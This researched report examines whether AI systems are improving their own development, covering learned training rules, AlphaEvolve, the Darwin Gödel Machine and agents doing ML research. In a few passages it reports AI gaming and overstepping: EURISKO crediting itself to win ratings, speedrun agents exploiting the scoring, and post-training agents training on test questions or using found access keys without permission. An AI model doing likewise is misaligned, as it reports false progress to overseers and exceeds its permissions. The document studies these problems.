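Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, left both decisions to training. Their agents make extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of play and outputs targets for the probability of each action and for the extra predictions. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network starts out random, so its first targets are useless.

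To improve the rule, the researchers ran a large population of agents, each in its own game and all sharing one meta-network. After a series of updates, they measured how well the agents played and calculated what small change to the meta-network would have raised their rewards. They made that change and repeated the process. Once the rule was good enough, they froze it and used it to train new agents in games that had not been used to develop it. By then, the extra predictions had come to serve purposes such as anticipating large rewards.

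The first rule, Disco57, is named after the 57 Atari video games used to find it. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a *Nature* article summarized in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, ahead of every published hand-designed rule. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale that normally puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack.

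Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional games, for 103 environments in all. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as the earlier rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark. Its gains on ProcGen and the three-dimensional games are unsurprising, since it had trained on them. Its results on two games that neither rule had trained on are better evidence. Disco103 reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to the best existing system in the puzzle game Sokoban.

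More environments therefore seem to help, but Disco103 also used nearly twice as many core-hours as Disco57. Disco57 used 128 agents and 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, while Disco103 used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Comparing the two rules cannot separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more compute, although Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with both.

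Independent researchers have found Disco103 good but not dominant on small problems. In Luo (2026), *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, it beat DQN in one game without breaks between rounds and lost to it in another. Luo also reversed the controls halfway through a simple catching game. DQN's agents recovered slightly better than Disco103's when both methods stored the same amount of old experience, though Disco103 had appeared much better when the amounts differed. In Gaspard (2026), *GREMLIN*, Disco103 beat DQN on two of six games. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and received the game's memory contents instead of images, so the test is better evidence of how widely the rule transfers than of its Atari score.

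### Clune's wider program

In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms" instead of designing AI piece by piece. These algorithms would learn the architecture and the learning rule, and generate the environments in which agents learn. Clune cited evolution as a precedent, since it is a simple process that eventually produced human brains. VeLO and DiscoRL belong to the learning-rule part of this program.

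Researchers had earlier tried automating the design of network architectures. In neural architecture search, a program proposes network designs, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to make better proposals. Weston and Foerster list it as an example of a system changing its own structure. Early searches needed hundreds of chips, but researchers soon cut the computation required by orders of magnitude, as they later did with learned optimizers. The searches produced good image classifiers, but a better image classifier is no better at designing networks, so the gains did not feed back into the search. Meanwhile, people designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

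Generated environments are the least developed part. DiscoRL used games made by people, which are limited in number. Gaspard tried replacing them with games defined by random neural networks, which a computer can generate without limit. Training on 16 such games for 616 GPU-hours produced a learning rule that beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six made by people, but beat DQN on only one. Gaspard used very little compute by DeepMind's standards, and the result doesn't show whether more would close the gap with DQN.

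### Why no runaway followed

The compute used to train VeLO is enough to explain why it didn't start a self-improvement loop. Even if VeLO had halved the compute for every training run, users would have had to apply it to runs that otherwise took a total of 8,000 TPU-months before it saved as much compute as its own training used. But no loop has started even now that a learned optimizer can be trained in 4.5 GPU-hours, so something else must be holding the method back.

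Poor transfer to larger models is part of the reason. The inner training runs have to be small because the outer loop needs so many of them, but savings matter most in the largest runs. Celo2 narrowed this gap considerably. But a developer about to spend months on a training run needs strong evidence that a learned rule will remain stable to the end, and the 1.3-billion-weight model used to test Celo2 is small for a language model.

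The deeper problem is that a learned optimizer provides its gain only once. If one halved the compute for any training run, including the runs that produce optimizers, the next optimizer would take half as much compute to develop, but it would have to bring a further saving for the self-improvement to continue. Burtsev's reproduction number, which counts only improvements that go into the next system, would be close to zero for VeLO, because VeLO could not train a successor of its own kind.

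The search also stays within limits that people set. DiscoRL's designers chose the agent's architecture, the form of the updates and the procedure for improving the meta-network. The outer loop can find the best rule of that form, but it cannot try other forms, even if one would work better. Systems that rewrite programs, and language-model agents that do research, have more freedom.

Supporters reply that the method improves with scale, as language models did. *Celo* cites earlier findings that learned optimizers handle unfamiliar tasks better as their training is scaled up. Learning rules have improved in a similar way. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described a rule that was trained only on toy problems and performed respectably but unremarkably on Atari. Five years later, a rule trained on real games beat the hand-designed ones. Metz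 and colleagues expected learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of training as compute and data grow, and they correctly predicted that the outer loop would need orders of magnitude less compute.

*Meta-Learning*, an undated blog post, calls the approach "the next scaling law". Its author concedes that past work dealt with small models and narrow tasks, and proposes training large language models to adapt their own weights to a particular user or codebase. That could make them more useful, but a model that has adapted itself to one company's software is not necessarily better at building its own successor.

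The reply is a good reason to expect better training rules, but a weaker reason to expect acceleration. A scaling law describes how much the rules improve when developers use more compute, but it doesn't show whether each rule reduces the compute needed to find the next. Discovering Disco103 took nearly twice as much compute as discovering Disco57, and the Atari-playing agents trained with Disco57 weren't used to discover it.

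## Programs that rewrite programs: AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Searching over program code removes most of the limits that designers set on a learned optimizer, because a program can express any calculation. Language models can now write these programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve other programs, including some that Google uses to train its AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by academic researchers and the startup Sakana AI, is a coding agent that edits its own code. Both found real improvements, but there is little evidence that either made its next round of improvements much faster.

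### How a program evolves

Data-center scheduling was one of AlphaEvolve's first uses. Google's scheduler has to assign each incoming job to a machine. If the jobs on a machine fill its memory while half its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. A short function ranks the machines for each job, and a better function wastes less. The search for one goes like this:

1. A person supplies a working version of the function and a second program that scores it, in this case by replaying past workloads in a simulator.
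2. The computer picks an earlier version from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The computer makes the change, runs the new version and scores it.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

The database also keeps some versions that differ from the best program so far, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that is useful in a later one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, used a fast language model to produce many proposals and a stronger model to produce occasional better ones. The search did clearly worse when they used only a small model, or when they made every proposal start from the original program.

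A search like this can require thousands of proposals, many of them wrong. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each one, 5,000 proposals would take about five months of full-time work. Automatic scoring also stops the model's mistakes from accumulating, because the search discards any program that fails its tests, however plausible it looks.

The method only works where a program can judge the results. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since much of natural science depends on physical experiments. The method can still be applied to some AI research. They consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test each candidate, which is enough to train a small model but far too little to test an idea at Gemini's scale.

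People also have to work out what the score should reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), Schlak reports that Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, considers verification the main obstacle to autonomous systems. Yang adds that people still choose which code the AI should improve.

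### Why a 23 percent gain became a 1 percent gain

AlphaEvolve's scheduling function recovers otherwise idle computing resources equal to an average of 0.7 percent of the total in Google's data centers. According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the function had already been in use for more than a year. The gain is spread over all of Google's computing, so only part of it helps AI research.

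AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. The training requires multiplying very large grids of numbers, which the chips do in smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the blocks. The kernel, the small program that does the multiplication, ran 23 percent faster on average than with the engineers' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

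A 23 percent kernel speed-up is consistent with a 1 percent saving in total training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3 percent, of its original time, a saving of 18.7 percent. If that saving is 1 percent of the whole training run, the kernel must originally have taken about 5.3 percent of the run. In a 100-day run, the kernel's share would fall from 5.3 days to 4.3, while the other 94.7 days stayed the same. Even a kernel that took no time would save only 5.3 days. A second 23 percent speed-up would save 0.8 days, less than the first, because the kernel would already take up less of the run.

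The larger benefit may have been saving engineers' time. Tuning such a kernel used to take specialists several months, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. It also made a kernel for attention, a core calculation in language models, 32 percent faster, though in a model that was already trained and in use. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip, but the chip-design software independently detected the same redundancy.

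AlphaEvolve can also find results that experts have missed. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time.

Google has since put AlphaEvolve to wider use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of its first year, describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a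 preview for Google's cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026.

Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1 percent on Gemini, probably because specialists had already tuned Gemini's training code for years. These are also the successes Google DeepMind chose to publicize. The review doesn't update the figure for Gemini's total training time, which would be the best indication of whether the gains are accumulating.

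### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve can revise some of its own prompts, but otherwise its search procedure stays as people wrote it. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, if it first proved that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a system built around a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

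The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a bare coding agent, a short program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring. OpenAI's o1 model analyzes the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on coding tasks. The new agent joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

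The main test was SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The starting agent solved 20 percent of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50 percent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Each iteration produced one new agent, but many agents had the same parent, so there were fewer than 80 successive generations.

On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain nearly a third smaller. Gains often shrink like this when the best of many agents is chosen by its score on a small set of tasks.

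The best agents could view and edit individual lines, make several attempts at a problem and choose among them, and take earlier attempts into account. People had already given other coding agents similar features, so part of the gain came from catching up with them. The top agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but worse than the leading proprietary ones.

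Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method changed or removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Self-editing helped the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gained 30 points on SWE-bench, but a version whose editing agent never improved still gained 19. Removing the archive did much more damage, because one bad edit then handicapped everything after it. On Polyglot, three runs of the full method averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain its 10-point lead over the fixed-editor version. Spending might explain some of the gap on SWE-bench, since the full run cost more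 than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the fixed-editor version. But the fixed editor's gains tapered off early, so more iterations might not have helped it much.

### What the fixed model rules out

Claude's weights never changed during the search. The agent could improve its instructions, tools and way of working, but it could not give the model new knowledge or make it reason better. The agent also could not change the archive, the scoring or o1's part in suggesting improvements.

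The evolved code also works with a better model, but the gains vary. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Some of its improvements seem to have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

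In principle, an agent could also rewrite the code that trains its model. Zhang and colleagues left this out because of the compute and complexity it would require. Their search cost about $275 per new agent, so they could afford dozens of failures. If every iteration required training a new language model, the same method would be too expensive for almost everyone. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

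### The successors of 2026

Later systems mostly kept the model fixed and changed other parts of the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to build on by how well each agent's descendants perform. This helps it find agents that score modestly but are good at producing better ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a version that compares several agents' attempts before making an edit, whereas the original method bases each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI uses simulations based on past searches to improve how it explores, without changing the coding agent.

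Other systems changed how rewrites are scored. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, making it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of a known test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. That could keep the tests challenging, but the agents are no longer measured against a fixed standard.

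Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a 60-task version of SWE-bench and 78.3 percent for a later system by Liu and colleagues. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison doesn't show that the self-improvement itself got better.

The most ambitious change was to let the agent edit its improvement procedure. A coding agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself, because both are coding, but the same isn't true of an agent that judges research papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program that can rewrite both. On predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a system designed by people.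 The zero is misleading, because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. But on Polyglot the new method reached 26.7 percent, slightly below the original, so it broadened the range of tasks without improving coding any faster.

### EURISKO and the knowledge it lacked

The idea of a program that revises its own methods is much older than language models. In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, then slowed down as it moved away from the concepts its heuristics had been written for. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also modify its heuristics and test the new ones. It helped Lenat design the fleets of spaceships with which he won a national war game tournament in 1981, and again in 1982. But Lenat regularly removed its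 bad ideas, and claimed about 60 percent of the credit for the win.

EURISKO also had a problem with its scoring. One new heuristic earned a near-perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code beyond the program's reach, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers later did with their scoring.

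EURISKO eventually stopped producing discoveries, and Lenat gave two explanations. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had benefited from its programming language, Lisp. Basic mathematical ideas are so short in Lisp that a small random change often produces another meaningful idea. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense, so people had to design a new language for EURISKO in which heuristics were short too.

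That helped, but it wasn't enough. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum concluded that the final obstacle was missing knowledge. A program learns things close to the knowledge it already has, and EURISKO had almost none about the everyday world. Lenat spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

Language models overcome much of both problems, because they contain a great deal of knowledge and their edits are far from random. But a fixed model's knowledge is also fixed, so the Darwin Gödel Machine may reach a limit like EURISKO's, only later, and stop improving once it has tried the improvements its model can generate.

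### Whether the next round went faster

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, so it contributed to its own next version. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and estimated that such improvements take months to reach the next AlphaEvolve. Many small savings could add up to more, but Google has not published a total.

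No comparable measurement exists for EURISKO. Some of its new heuristics helped find others, but Lenat applied his own judgment throughout the process, so the program's contribution is hard to separate from his.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a much shorter loop, producing a new agent about every four hours. When agents edited themselves, 51.3 percent of new agents were usable, meaning they could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent made every edit. That is a 58 percent increase, but the self-editing run was also more expensive. Assuming 80 attempts in both runs, each usable agent cost about $540 with self-editing and $380 without it. The extra money partly paid for better agents and more testing, so the higher cost doesn't cancel the benefit.

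*Hyperagents* tests more directly whether such a system gets better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent for a new task, which was to grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents reached 63 percent accuracy. Agents from the original, unevolved procedure stayed at 0, as did those from the older Darwin Gödel Machine's procedures, adapted by hand to paper review and robotics. Transferring only the part that proposes improvements gave nearly the full benefit, so the system had become better at improving agents.

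The advantage didn't keep growing. When the researchers let the whole program continue to change for 200 iterations, the experienced version reached 64 percent and one starting from scratch reached 61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced version had also needed 100 iterations to gain its experience. With the 50 attempts on the new task, that makes 150, compared with at most 200 from scratch, so experience reduced the total for a single new task by at most about a quarter. The reduction would be larger if the same procedure helped with many tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model stayed the same in all of these experiments.

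## AI agents doing research on language models

Training a new language model at every step was too expensive for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but small models are far cheaper, and some now train in under two minutes. An agent working on these can repeat the whole research loop many times, proposing a change, editing the training code, running the experiment and deciding what to try next. Agents have matched or beaten good human work on several such tasks when people gave them a score to improve. They do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a result.

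### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The original model is the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and has 124 million weights. Each entry must use eight H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not trained on. Contestants can change the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code.

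Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times and new inventions 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the 31-fold speed-up. Muon, the optimizer that learned optimizers have struggled to beat, was one of the new inventions.

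Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, though many recent human records were no deeper. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, and the human contributors had missed it. METR could not tell how many other attempts had failed or how closely people had guided the agents.

In July 2026, METR (2026) reported a more controlled test. Six models, working as agents, started from the same record training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had five days and up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. Because training times vary at random, METR reran each improved version more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 percent.

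METR compared this with the cost of human labor. Relying mainly on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1 percent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. At that price, Opus 4.8 and a human contributor would make equal progress on a budget of about $3,300, and the human would make more on a larger budget. METR calls this break-even budget the agent's expenditure horizon. The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human labor, falling to $120 if a 1 percent gain costs $1,000 and rising to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

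Running the agent twice would not double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the lower branches starts quickly and then runs out of fruit. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the training code, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas worth accepting, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other ideas exploited the scoring, for example by stopping at the first check where the loss reached 3.28.

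Agents can look far more impressive when the code they are given has more left to improve. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites a test by the company in which Claude speeds up the training code for another small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Competitors had already spent two years improving the speedrun's code, so a gain of 1.5 percent there may be harder to find than a much larger gain on Anthropic's test.

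### Better models run better experiments

A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. The AI company Prime Intellect let OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents work on this track for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs, and Anthropic's agent got down to 2,930 steps, 2 percent below the human record, which was then 2,990. By August, the best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

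Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test that month, with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. After the first day it had closed 41 percent, while GPT-5.5 had closed 8 percent.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same useful ideas. They differed in how they ran their experiments. Two training runs of identical code end with slightly different losses, so a small improvement is easy to miss. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or mistook their own bugs for flaws in the idea. Stronger models repeated runs with doubtful results and retested rejected ideas after other parts of the code had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs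 of changes that each worsened results alone but improved them together.

These results are noisy too. Two runs with the same model and setup were typically 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs beyond that. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be explained by noise, but the order of models with similar scores means little. In a different test by the startup Intology, agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

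### Autoresearch and the startup Recursive

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, built autoresearch, a very simple version of the research loop. An agent edits the code for training a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the loss falls. At that speed, it can try up to about a hundred changes in a night.

In March 2026, Karpathy left his autoresearch agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model, and it found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent chose which changes to make to a model Karpathy had picked, and it was judged by a score he had also picked.

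Several dozen people, using hundreds of agents between them, then worked together to improve the starting code. Recursive, a GV-backed startup, tried to beat their best result. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to choose its next experiments. The system works on many lines of research at once and combines those that look promising. It also checks for reward hacks, which are ways of raising the score without making the intended improvement.

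| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss after five minutes of training (bits per byte) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 GPU kernels (1.0 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first result is the largest in practical terms, because the community's best code needs about 1.3 times as much training as the new code to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. The system also beat the community from a much weaker starting point, although Recursive concedes that its underlying models may already have learned many of the techniques. The speedrun gain is 2.8 percent, which METR estimates would take a human contributor about 44 hours to find.

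People outside the system again set the goals and the scoring. Recursive chose these tasks partly because they have clear measures of success, little random variation and tests that it could protect against reward hacks. The tasks are therefore close to the best case for automated research.

In a July press release from Amazon (2026) about a cloud-computing deal, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the system could "outperform years of human optimization" and that its advantage would compound. The first claim is true in the sense that people had spent two years lowering the speedrun record before the system took another 2.8 percent off it. The June results don't support the claim that the advantage would compound. A better 124-million-weight model doesn't improve the much larger models that run Recursive's agents. Faster kernels could make later experiments cheaper, but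 to show compounding, Recursive would have to show that its next round of discoveries came sooner as a result.

### Agents that post-train other models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that makes a model useful as an assistant. The agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, train the model and decide what to try next. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained.

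*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) has newer scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, with two of the best general-purpose coding agents.

| Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
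| Science questions (GPQA) | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained base model averaged 4.5 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about four fifths of the official version's gain. GPT-5.5 had averaged 27.5 percent with the same base model. The March figures cover all four base models, so they are not directly comparable, but agents have clearly improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table.

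Comparing the agents with human teams is unfair to both sides. The agents had only ten hours and one chip, limits the developers' teams did not face. But an agent could concentrate on a single benchmark, while the official model has to do well at many tasks. A score of 93.5 percent on tool use therefore doesn't mean the agent built a better assistant.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. An agent that did this in a real laboratory would report progress it had not made.

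Most attempts to raise these scores give the agent better tools or a more structured way of working. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an attempt to change the model itself. The researchers generate many runnable post-training tasks and record agents working on them. These records can then be used to teach a model to post-train other models. The resulting meta-model would have learned only from tasks that a program can score, so it might not improve on questions without a score.

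### Six days to answer an open question

Developers can test research agents by submitting their papers to a conference. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it as agreed. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted ones. Developers can also submit many papers and publicize only the successes.

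In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

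The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original researchers.

When they tested those ideas, both agents rejected promising hypotheses after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. They had started with their most ambitious ideas, so these hasty rejections left them with the weakest. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the tabular model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

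Both agents had their drafts reviewed by a separate AI, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions, and would have been disqualified for that alone.

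Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their failures were instead errors of judgment, and almost all of these errors recurred in a second attempt at one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own solutions. None of these problems seems large enough to explain such low scores if the papers were good. A bigger uncertainty is how much AI development depends on such open-ended questions, since a company can often choose a measure and improve its results on it.

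### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on work its staff do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders applied the standard they expect of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results, in which the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

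Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

Skill at graphic design has little bearing on AI research, but the models failed on the research tasks in familiar ways. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with that bias will struggle to learn from a rejected draft or recognize when another approach is better.

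### A lasting weakness or a lag

Research takes much less judgment when results can be scored. An agent with poor judgment can still make progress by trying hundreds of changes and keeping those that raise the score. On an open question, which has no such score, the agent has to decide what evidence would settle it, whether an experiment was large enough to support a conclusion, and when to start again.

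This weakness may last. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so models get less practice at judging which research is worth doing. Even the strongest models in Prime Intellect's test produced no fundamentally new method. The agents in the six-day experiment already had the criticism they needed, so better feedback alone would not have been enough.

One argument for a lag is that Kirgis and colleagues used an older model, Opus 4.8. It closed 39 percent of the gap in Prime Intellect's test, less than half as much as Fable 5. Fable 5 also did the things the six-day agents failed to do, such as repeating doubtful experiments and returning to ideas it had rejected. Some of what looks like research judgment may therefore improve as models get better at scored work. Epoch AI's results are mixed on this point. Claude's average rose by 17 points between the October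 and November reports, while the average for OpenAI's model did not change.

If AI reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, developers could also use their verdicts as the missing score in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as one that could tell the difference.

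Clark argues that agents may not need much originality, because AI advances mostly when developers enlarge a system, find out what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Clark thinks agents could do this without radical ideas, though AI would improve more slowly than with them. The speedrun partly supports this, since METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate contributions. But many of those contributions applied ideas that researchers had worked out elsewhere. Agents that only recombine known methods could advance quickly for a while, then slow down as they used up those methods.

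The evidence for a lag is fairly good for running experiments, where newer models are plainly better, but much weaker for choosing questions and recognizing a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the six-day test with newer models, which would help to separate the two.

### Whether the gains carry over to large models

Some discoveries on small models do carry over to larger ones. Developers have used the Muon optimizer, which began in the speedrun, to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy's 20 changes still helped when the number of layers doubled to 24, although a model that size is tiny by commercial standards.

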